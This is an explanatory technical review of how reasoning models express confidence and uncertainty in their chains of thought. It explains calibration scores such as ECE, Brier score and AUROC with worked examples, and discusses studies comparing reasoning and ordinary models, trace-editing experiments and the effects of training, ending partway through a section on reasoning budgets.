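# Expressed confidence and uncertainty in reasoning models' chains of thought

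## How does a reasoning model express confidence, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the type well known. Ordinary chat models can also work step by step, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, observe that reasoning models try alternative approaches, check their answers and backtrack, and that their traces often contain phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", which chat models rarely write.

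A reasoning model's chain of thought contains a lot of apparent doubt. A reader can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers have studied whether either kind of expression is reliable, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they study models that were trained differently and score different things.

### Training stages

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text, and the result is a base model. Mid-training is a shorter phase on more specialised data. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text with general data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves.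 For reasoning models it takes two main forms, and many models get both. Fine-tuning on traces trains the model to imitate reasoning traces, often those of a stronger model (distillation). Reinforcement learning has the model write its own solutions, and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 model family with the data and checkpoints from every stage of training, so outsiders can trace a verbal habit back to the point where it first appears. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The "Think" version then went through fine-tuning on traces, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning.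 The team also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model without first fine-tuning it on traces, an approach called zero-RL. However, the base model had already seen thinking traces, because the team deliberately included them in the mid-training data. If the zero-RL model writes "Wait", it may therefore have picked up the habit in mid-training and not from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually relies on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1-Zero, the zero-RL model in *DeepSeek-R1*, with this reward and an equally weighted one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The main DeepSeek-R1 model also had fine-tuning stages, and the company distilled smaller models from it,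 the R1-Distill series, which appear in many studies of confidence.

The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step. The same number applies to the whole solution, so a "Wait" in a right solution gets credit along with the arithmetic that produced the answer, whether or not the "Wait" helped. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer stated with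 0.95 confidence earns the same 0 as one stated with 0.5.

### Three kinds of expression

In an invented trace, a model has to say how many positive divisors 360 has and give the probability that its answer is right.

> I could list them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12. Factorising is quicker. 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. The count is maybe the product of the exponents, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Wait, each exponent needs one added first, since a prime can also appear zero times. So 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Hmm, let me check that. 4 × 3 is 12, and 12 × 2 is 24. The answer is 24. Confidence: 0.9.

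The 0.9 at the end is stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence. The model gave it because it was asked to. Yoon and colleagues instructed their models to solve the problem, reason about their own confidence, and then pick one of ten bins running from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Several reasoning models mostly skipped the second step, and the researchers had to force it.

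The way confidence is requested affects what a model reports. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models (not reasoning models) for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. A number from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a settled estimate inside the model, at least for models of this size.

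"Maybe" is a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt. "Wait" and "Hmm" are revision markers, which announce reconsideration whether or not it happens. In the trace, the model backtracks after "Wait" by replacing a wrong formula with a right one, but after "Hmm" it only repeats a multiplication and gets the same result. Near the start, it backtracks without a marker when it switches from listing to factorising. A count of "Wait" will therefore include some cases where the model changes nothing and miss some where it changes its approach. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often accompany reconsideration in DeepSeek's traces, but this doesn't show how often the phrases appear without reconsideration. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one Olmo 3 solution that contains "wait" 36 times, including in "Wait,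 2 is 2/1."

### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model's answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence should be correct. Stated confidence discriminates if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. Researchers measure these properties with three scores.

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually bins of equal width, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Then

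ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. With c for the stated confidence and z for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong),

Brier score = mean of (c − z)² over all answers

Lower is better for both. The third score, AUROC, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets you win, with a tie worth half a win:

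AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on six and gets five right, and it states 0.6 on the other four and gets one right. Accuracy in the 0.9 bin is 5/6, a gap of 0.067, and accuracy in the 0.6 bin is 1/4, a gap of 0.35. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.18. For the Brier score, the five right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81, while the right answer at 0.6 contributes 0.16 and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. These sum to 2.10, so the mean is 0.21. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the two are tied in 8, and the wrong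 answer has the higher confidence in 1. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (15 + 4)/24 = 19/24, or about 0.79.

The half credit for ties matters for language models because they repeat the same few round numbers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the formula without it. Under that formula, the ten answers above score 15/24, or about 0.63, and a model that always states the same confidence scores 0 instead of 0.5.

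Suppose two other models get the same six questions right and the same four wrong but state their confidence differently.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six (five right), 0.6 on four (one right) | 0.18 | **0.21** | 0.79 |
| 0.6 on all ten | **0** | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.98 on the four wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | **1.00** |

Which model does better depends on the score used. The model that always states 0.6 is perfectly calibrated because it gets 60% of its answers right, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. The model that states 0.99 or 0.98 gives every correct answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, but anyone who took the 0.98 at face value would accept four wrong answers.

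The Brier score sits between the two because it contains both properties. Statisticians split it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between each bin's confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins. Resolution is the squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy). The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which in the worked example is 0.052 − 0.082 + 0.24 = 0.21. The constant forecaster scores 0.24 because its reliability and resolution terms are both zero.

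Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, after calibration, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the base rate, but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). ECE also depended on the number of bins. For a third signal, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations), ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when the researchers used ten bins instead of fifteen.

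Accuracy also affects these scores. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, prompted GPT-4 to work step by step on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was an excellent 0.064, even though its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it had stated 100% throughout a test where it got half the answers right, its ECE would have been 0.5. When two models differ in accuracy, a lower ECE or Brier score may only mean that the model with the lower score solves more problems.

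AUROC avoids part of this trouble and works on any signal that can rank answers, including a count of hedges, which can't naturally be read as a probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for stated confidence too, because models often use the numerical scale badly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a ranking is less useful in deployment, where somebody has to decide what a 0.9 means. The choice depends on the use. A ranking is enough to send the lowest-ranked tenth of answers to a human checker, but weighing a single answer against the consequences of being wrong requires the number.

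Before 2025, the main finding on stated confidence was that ordinary chat models mostly stated high values. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight datasets and got mostly values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reported similar results. It added that stated confidence was better calibrated than the raw probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, but that methods which estimate uncertainty from the tokens generally did better than stated confidence. Those models did not reason at length, and their scores should not be used to judge current systems.

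Recent models still bunch their confidence scores. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that six of them use only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100, although their AUROC stays relatively high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of responses from three small open models to mathematics problems stated a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also got high values.

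### Three tests

All three scores compare an expression with the answer key, which covers only part of what a reader might want to know about a "maybe" in a trace. A reader might ask whether it predicts a wrong answer, whether it matches the model's internal state by appearing when the model leans only weakly towards what it is writing, and whether the answer would have been different without it.

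Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they need a proxy to test whether its words match that confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, sample further responses to the same question and use the share that do not contradict the sentence under study. Other researchers train a probe, or cut the reasoning off partway and see what the model answers (a forced answer). *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness to the model's own confidence from "factual" calibration, which is agreement with correctness. To test whether a word expressing confidence affects what the model writes next, researchers delete, insert or suppress the word and let the model continue.

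A model's expressed confidence can predict its errors without matching anything in its internal state. Human writers hedge more on questions that look hard, and a model that has learned this habit will hedge on the questions it gets wrong more often, even with no access to its own state. Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem when they trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its sampled answers would disagree. At the earliest layer where the probes worked, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 factual-recall settings.

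A model can also express its confidence accurately and still be wrong. If it has firmly learned a false date, it will give that date in every sample without hedging. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) counts such a response as faithful because its definition of faithful uncertainty requires only that decisiveness track the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is true.

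Neither result shows whether the words affect what the model does next. A hedge may reflect real doubt and predict errors well without changing the reasoning that follows. A "Wait" inserted at random can make a model recheck its work and change its answer, even though the word's position carries no information about where the mistake was. A confidence number stated after the final answer cannot change that answer, because the model cannot alter text it has already written. The number can only affect what a person or another program does next.

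Much of the apparent conflict in the literature on revision markers such as "Wait" comes from conflating these tests. Kou and colleagues list findings that seem contradictory. Suppressing the markers only slightly reduces the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, yet shifts in the reasoning occur where probes detect a change in the model's belief state. Both findings can be true of the same marker, because suppression tests whether the marker affects the outcome, while probes test whether it matches the model's internal state.

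## Are reasoning models better calibrated than models that do not reason at length?

Reasoning models are mostly better calibrated, at least among open models of about 32 billion parameters answering short questions with a known answer. In the most direct comparison, by Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely than the other models' did in nearly every setting. It is less clear whether reasoning models are also better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, because that depends partly on the format in which they report confidence.

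### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model from the same backbone. They paired R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview with Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. For Qwen3, they compared the same model with its thinking mode on and off.

Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, such as which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. All the models got the same instructions, so the ordinary models also worked step by step before answering. The study therefore compares short, direct reasoning with what the researchers call slow thinking,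 which is long reasoning that includes exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking.

They report that the reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 settings. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen, a difference of 0.087, while accuracy was almost the same (0.718 and 0.727). If Qwen2.5-Instruct had kept its stated confidence and raised its accuracy to 0.727, its ECE would have fallen by only about 0.009, so nearly all of the difference comes from the confidence the models state. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bins, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range.

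Calibration is harder to compare when the models' accuracy differs a lot. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, EXAONE-Deep had an ECE of 0.036, against 0.156 for its counterpart, but it also answered 81% of the questions correctly, against 60%. The higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement in ECE. GLM-Z1's result on NonambigQA is more convincing because its ECE was 0.037 lower than GLM-4's even though its accuracy was also 0.07 lower.

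The three exceptions that the researchers discuss all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on both mathematical sets, and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct beat EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. The researchers attribute these results to the format. A non-reasoning model tends to state 95% when the answer it worked out is among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it isn't. These two values are enough to separate many right answers from wrong ones, even though both are too high. The researchers call this advantage unearned, which seems a little harsh, since a missing answer is evidence of a mistake and the reasoning models saw the same options. Free-form questions don't provide this cue, so AUROC scores from multiple-choice tests may not carry over to them.

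The count of 33 should be 32, because the preprint's full results contain a fourth exception. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.105, worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.094. The preprint's rows for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are also identical to three decimals on all six sets. Two separately trained models would not produce this by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Without those two models, the reasoning models still did better on all three scores in 20 of 24 settings.

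The doubt about Qwen3 matters because Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison in the study. It uses the same weights in both modes, while the other pairs are separate checkpoints with different post-training, any part of which might have changed how they state confidence. The researchers ran Qwen3 again with verbal labels alone, and those results are not duplicates. On NonambigQA, turning thinking on changed accuracy only from 0.510 to 0.516, while ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.246 and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.710. A difference in weights can't explain these improvements.

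### The format changes which score improves

In the main experiment, the models chose a verbal label attached to a range of probabilities. Yoon and colleagues also tried labels without numbers and numbers without bins. Each cell below gives the figure for Qwen2.5-Instruct first, then the one for R1-Distill-Qwen.

| Format | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
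| Label with a range | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Label only | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.756 → 0.762 | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.705 → 0.736 |
| Plain number | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |

With labels and ranges, R1-Distill-Qwen is much better calibrated but only slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones (AUROC). The AUROC difference on TriviaQA is 0.013, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02 that the researchers found when they resampled the questions. With plain numbers, AUROC improves a lot and calibration error (ECE) barely changes.

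Results were similar for the other pairs. When confidence was given as a plain number, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons (four pairs on two datasets), by 0.05 to 0.15. But on NonambigQA its ECE was worse in three of the four pairs, with one of those differences only 0.001. The largest difference was for GLM, where ECE was 0.306 for the reasoning model and 0.217 for its counterpart. A developer who asks a reasoning model for a bare percentage should therefore not expect calibration as good as in the main experiment.

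Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports ECE between 0.16 and 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to replace each stated value with an estimate of the model's accuracy at that value, reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. This correction never reverses the order of two answers, so it does little for a model that ranks its answers badly. If labelled answers from the same task are available, gains in AUROC are therefore probably worth more than gains in ECE.

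R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage in ranking may also depend on being made to assess its confidence. Yoon and colleagues had to force three models, R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1, to do this by inserting the start of a confidence assessment into the trace. Without the insertion, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.063, still about half that of Qwen2.5-Instruct, its counterpart. But its AUROC fell to 0.763 on TriviaQA and 0.718 on NonambigQA, marginally below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.769 and 0.720. The AUROC advantage also disappeared when the researchers kept the insertion but sampled the model's text at its recommended setting instead of always taking the most likely token.

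Similar help, a second turn in which to assess their confidence, made most of the ordinary models worse at ranking. AUROC fell on both factual sets for three of the four; for Qwen2.5-Instruct on TriviaQA it fell from 0.769 to 0.714. Only Qwen3 with thinking off improved, from 0.650 to 0.674 on TriviaQA and from 0.572 to 0.620 on NonambigQA. Other prompts from earlier work sometimes did better. When asked for four candidate answers with a confidence for each, EXAONE-3.5-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.771 on TriviaQA, against 0.763 for EXAONE-Deep. So for some pairs, a better prompt closes part of the gap between the ordinary model and the reasoning model.

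Even the better-calibrated models rarely express confidence below 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence seldom fell below the bin centred on 55%. This does little harm on TriviaQA, where the model answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly and was nearly perfectly calibrated above 60% confidence. But on NonambigQA it answered only about half correctly, and its ECE was 0.195.

### Confidence at successive points of a trace

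To find out when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%, and each time made the model give an answer and state its confidence. They used the two factual sets because accuracy on them changes little when a model stops early.

In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Its forced answer was Cleisthenes, which is correct, at every point, but its stated confidence changed as it reasoned. Confidence rose when the model recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. It was highest after a final check.

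Across many traces, the reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as they reasoned. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE fell by about 0.007 and its AUROC rose by about 0.008 with each step, while its accuracy rose by 0.003. Most trends for reasoning models were statistically significant. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend, and when they did, their calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they began reasoning.

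The experiment compares earlier and later parts of traces that the models ended themselves, so it doesn't show that more reasoning always helps. When the researchers made models continue by appending "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve.

It is also unclear what a model learns from its trace about its own chance of being right. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before and after reasoning estimates different quantities:

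before reasoning: P(answer is right | question)

after answering: P(answer is right | question, trace, answer)

A confidence estimate can describe the chance that the model will solve the problem, whatever answer it gives, or the chance that one particular answer is correct. In the second case, the trace may contain evidence about that answer. The forced answers in the experiment fall between these cases, because the model sees the question, part of the trace and the answer it has just given. If the answer stays fixed, an ideal forecaster's expected Brier score cannot get worse as it receives more information. We should therefore expect improvement along the trace if the text contains useful evidence and the model uses it, even if the model has no special access to its internal state.

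Writing a chain of thought does not always improve calibration in models that do not reason at length. A short chain of thought often goes straight to one answer and gives reasons for it, and a reader who sees only reasons in favour may become too confident. If this explains the difference between these models and reasoning models, removing the alternative answers from a longer trace should make calibration worse.

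### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen by editing its traces and asking it again for an answer and a confidence level. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed or paraphrased hedges and otherwise changed as little as possible. In another, it removed alternatives, revisions and backtracking, keeping only what supported the final answer. The third version lacked the inserted passage about confidence.

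| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or revisions | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 0.722 and 0.731 in every version that kept some trace, so the differences in ECE come mostly from stated confidence. Removing alternatives and revisions worsened ECE the most. On TriviaQA, the resulting one-sided trace gave a slightly worse ECE than no trace. Removing the passage about confidence affected ECE much less, and the researchers conclude that thinking about the question helps more than thinking about one's confidence in the answer.

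The evidence for a loss of calibration is convincing, but the evidence for an effect on ranking is less so. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the part of each trace before the passage about confidence, so the edited versions apparently lacked that passage too. If so, they should be compared with the second row of the table. By that comparison, removing alternatives and revisions still raises ECE on NonambigQA from 0.187 to 0.341, but AUROC rises slightly, from 0.718 to 0.728. On TriviaQA, AUROC falls from 0.763 to 0.734.

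The edit also both shortens the trace and removes the evidence that other answers were plausible. A trace that argues for Denmark without mentioning Sweden or Norway contains less reason to doubt Denmark. The result supports the view that mentioning alternatives in the trace keeps the stated confidence lower. It doesn't show that backtracking has a further effect, since a plain list of rejected candidates might lower confidence just as much, and the researchers did not test one.

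Removing hedges worsened ECE but improved AUROC on both sets. On TriviaQA, the model now stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and the 95% answers were generally right. The researchers attribute the higher AUROC to the model using only two confidence levels. That can't be the whole explanation when ties count as half, because merging two levels turns every pair of answers across them into a tie. This lowers AUROC unless the finer ranking was worse than chance. The model must have separated right answers from wrong ones better after the edit.

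Hedges may lower stated confidence for right and wrong answers alike and so add noise to the ranking. Alternatively, GPT-4.1, which can answer many trivia questions itself, may have written the correct claims more firmly than the incorrect ones. The edit was also imperfect. The researchers judged 91 of 100 inspected traces satisfactory, and their printed example of a trace without hedges still contains the words "Wait, maybe it's from another country." The experiment does show that wording affects stated confidence. When a trace has much the same content but fewer expressions of doubt, the model states more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

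### Long reasoning in ordinary models

If slow thinking causes the improvement, an ordinary model should benefit from it too. Yoon and colleagues prompted three ordinary models with three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen, taken from TriviaQA questions outside the test set. All three models improved on ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both factual datasets. GLM-4 gained the most. On TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose from 0.783 to 0.800.

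These figures overstate the gain because the baseline is the two-turn prompt, which had made some of the models worse. With the original one-turn prompt, GLM-4 already had an ECE of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.675, though its improvement over that baseline is still substantial. Against the one-turn baseline, Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC gain on TriviaQA shrinks to 0.015, and its gain on NonambigQA becomes a loss, from 0.720 to 0.696. ECE improved for all three models on both datasets with either baseline.

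Yoon and colleagues describe this experiment in the published version of their abstract as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". That claim is too strong, because the examples changed the length, tone and structure of the responses together, and the reported comparison has no version with three ordinary worked examples. Some of the benefit could come from seeing examples at all, or from copying a more hesitant style. The experiment does show that models can benefit from long traces without being trained on them.

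### Does the confidence come from the trace?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether a model can report its uncertainty directly or has to write out alternatives first. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions. When the model answered immediately and then stated its confidence, it was often overconfident. Semantic entropy was a more reliable signal on the same questions.

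To calculate semantic entropy, one samples many answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × log of that share)

If all ten sampled answers are Denmark, the entropy is 0. If seven are Denmark, two Sweden and one Norway, it is about 0.80 with natural logarithms. The method uses far more computation than a single direct answer, and *Read Your Own Mind* proposes that it works because the extra tokens explore the answers the model might give. A long trace could explore them within one response. In the paper's experiments, forcing the model to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more informative, including on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

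They then gave the trace to a separate model and asked it to estimate the confidence. Its estimates were very similar to those of the model that wrote the trace. The stated confidence may therefore be little more than a summary of the alternatives in the trace, which fits the finding that R1-Distill-Qwen became overconfident after GPT-4.1 removed them. But the study used only 270 questions, so even if half the answers are right, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. It also tested only one model, the one Yoon and colleagues used for their edited traces.

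The match with an outside reader shows that the trace contains enough information to produce the number, but it doesn't prove that the model gets the number that way. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites other work from 2026 which found that models compute their confidence automatically while they generate an answer, store it in the activations near the answer and retrieve it when asked. The stored values explained variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not. This can be consistent with the idea that no usable signal exists before the model explores alternatives, because a model that has just written a long trace could compute the stored value from that trace. For a direct answer, the model may store a value that is too high, which would fit the same paper's report that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum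 confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt.

### Larger and newer models

The 32-billion-parameter models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size, which suggests that larger models should have it too. Two studies from 2026 partly support this, although neither repeats the matched-pair design.

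*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five larger reasoning models: o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. In LifeEval, one of its question sets, an estimate counts as correct if it falls within a given number of years of the truth, and the researchers know the actual probability of being correct. Stated confidence correlated with that probability at 0.94 on average for the five reasoning models and at 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models also gave finer-grained confidence values, of which 61.1% were multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for the ordinary chat models.

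A correlation of 0.94 does not establish good calibration, because a model that always stated 20 points less than the true probability would have a correlation of 1. LifeEval also has four levels of difficulty, so a model can score well largely by recognising that a wide margin is easier to hit than a narrow one. Across all models in the study, stated confidence was too low for a margin of 20 years (80.5%, against an actual accuracy of 92.0%) and tended to be too high on logic puzzles and hallucination detection. The study also averages over groups of different models, so some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.48 may come from size or general ability.

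*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers Gemini Flash 3, Qwen 235B Think, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-Oss-120B on four benchmarks, including very hard expert-level questions. It compares stated confidence with a calibrated measure based on the probability the model assigns to its answer tokens. In ordinary models, the token-based measure consistently separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In the reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of seven combinations of model and benchmark.

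That makes stated confidence relatively more useful in reasoning models, but it doesn't show that they state it more accurately, because the token-based measure may have become worse. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, the trace has usually settled the answer, so the answer tokens get a high probability even if the model was uncertain for much of the trace. The researchers treat the measure as only a partial reference for this reason. They also found that stated confidence in these models still tracked commitment to the chosen answer more closely than whether the answer was right.

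## When does more reasoning make stated confidence worse?

The direct way to test whether extra reasoning on a question makes a model's confidence estimates worse is to give one model the same questions with a small and a large reasoning budget, usually set by a token limit or an effort setting such as low or high. Three other comparisons also involve more and less reasoning, but they don't test this directly. A reasoning model and an ordinary one differ in training as well as in trace length. Cutting a trace at an early and a late point, as Yoon and colleagues did, shows how confidence develops within a trace that the model ended itself. Sorting finished traces by length mostly separates hard questions from easy ones.

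Changes in accuracy complicate all four comparisons, because of a simple property of ECE:

ECE ≥ |mean stated confidence − accuracy|

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average stated confidence minus its accuracy. So if the model stays overconfident in every bin and its ECE falls by less than its accuracy rises, its average stated confidence has gone up, and if its ECE falls by more, its average stated confidence has gone down.

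### Fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models that share a base model but differ in post-training. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, they tested an instruction-tuned model (Qwen2.5), a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces (R1-Distill-Qwen), and a model that other developers had made from R1-Distill-Qwen by reinforcement learning (DeepCoder at 14 billion, Skywork-OR1 at 32 billion). In the main experiment, the models stated their confidence as a percentage. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

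| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 51.3%, 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 31.2%, 0.446 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 50.4%, 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7%, 0.472 | 73.3%, 0.152 | 84.7%, 0.074 |
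| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 36.2%, 0.442 |

On the four reasoning sets, fine-tuning on traces greatly reduced ECE, but higher accuracy can explain most of the reduction. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose by 0.232 and ECE fell by 0.194, so the fine-tuned model probably stated slightly higher confidence than the ordinary one. The same is true on AIME and SuperGPQA. At 14 billion parameters, ECE fell by 0.01 to 0.07 more than accuracy rose on all four sets, which suggests the fine-tuned model stated somewhat lower confidence.

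The baseline also depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second turn, Qwen2.5-32B's expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, compared with 0.193 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

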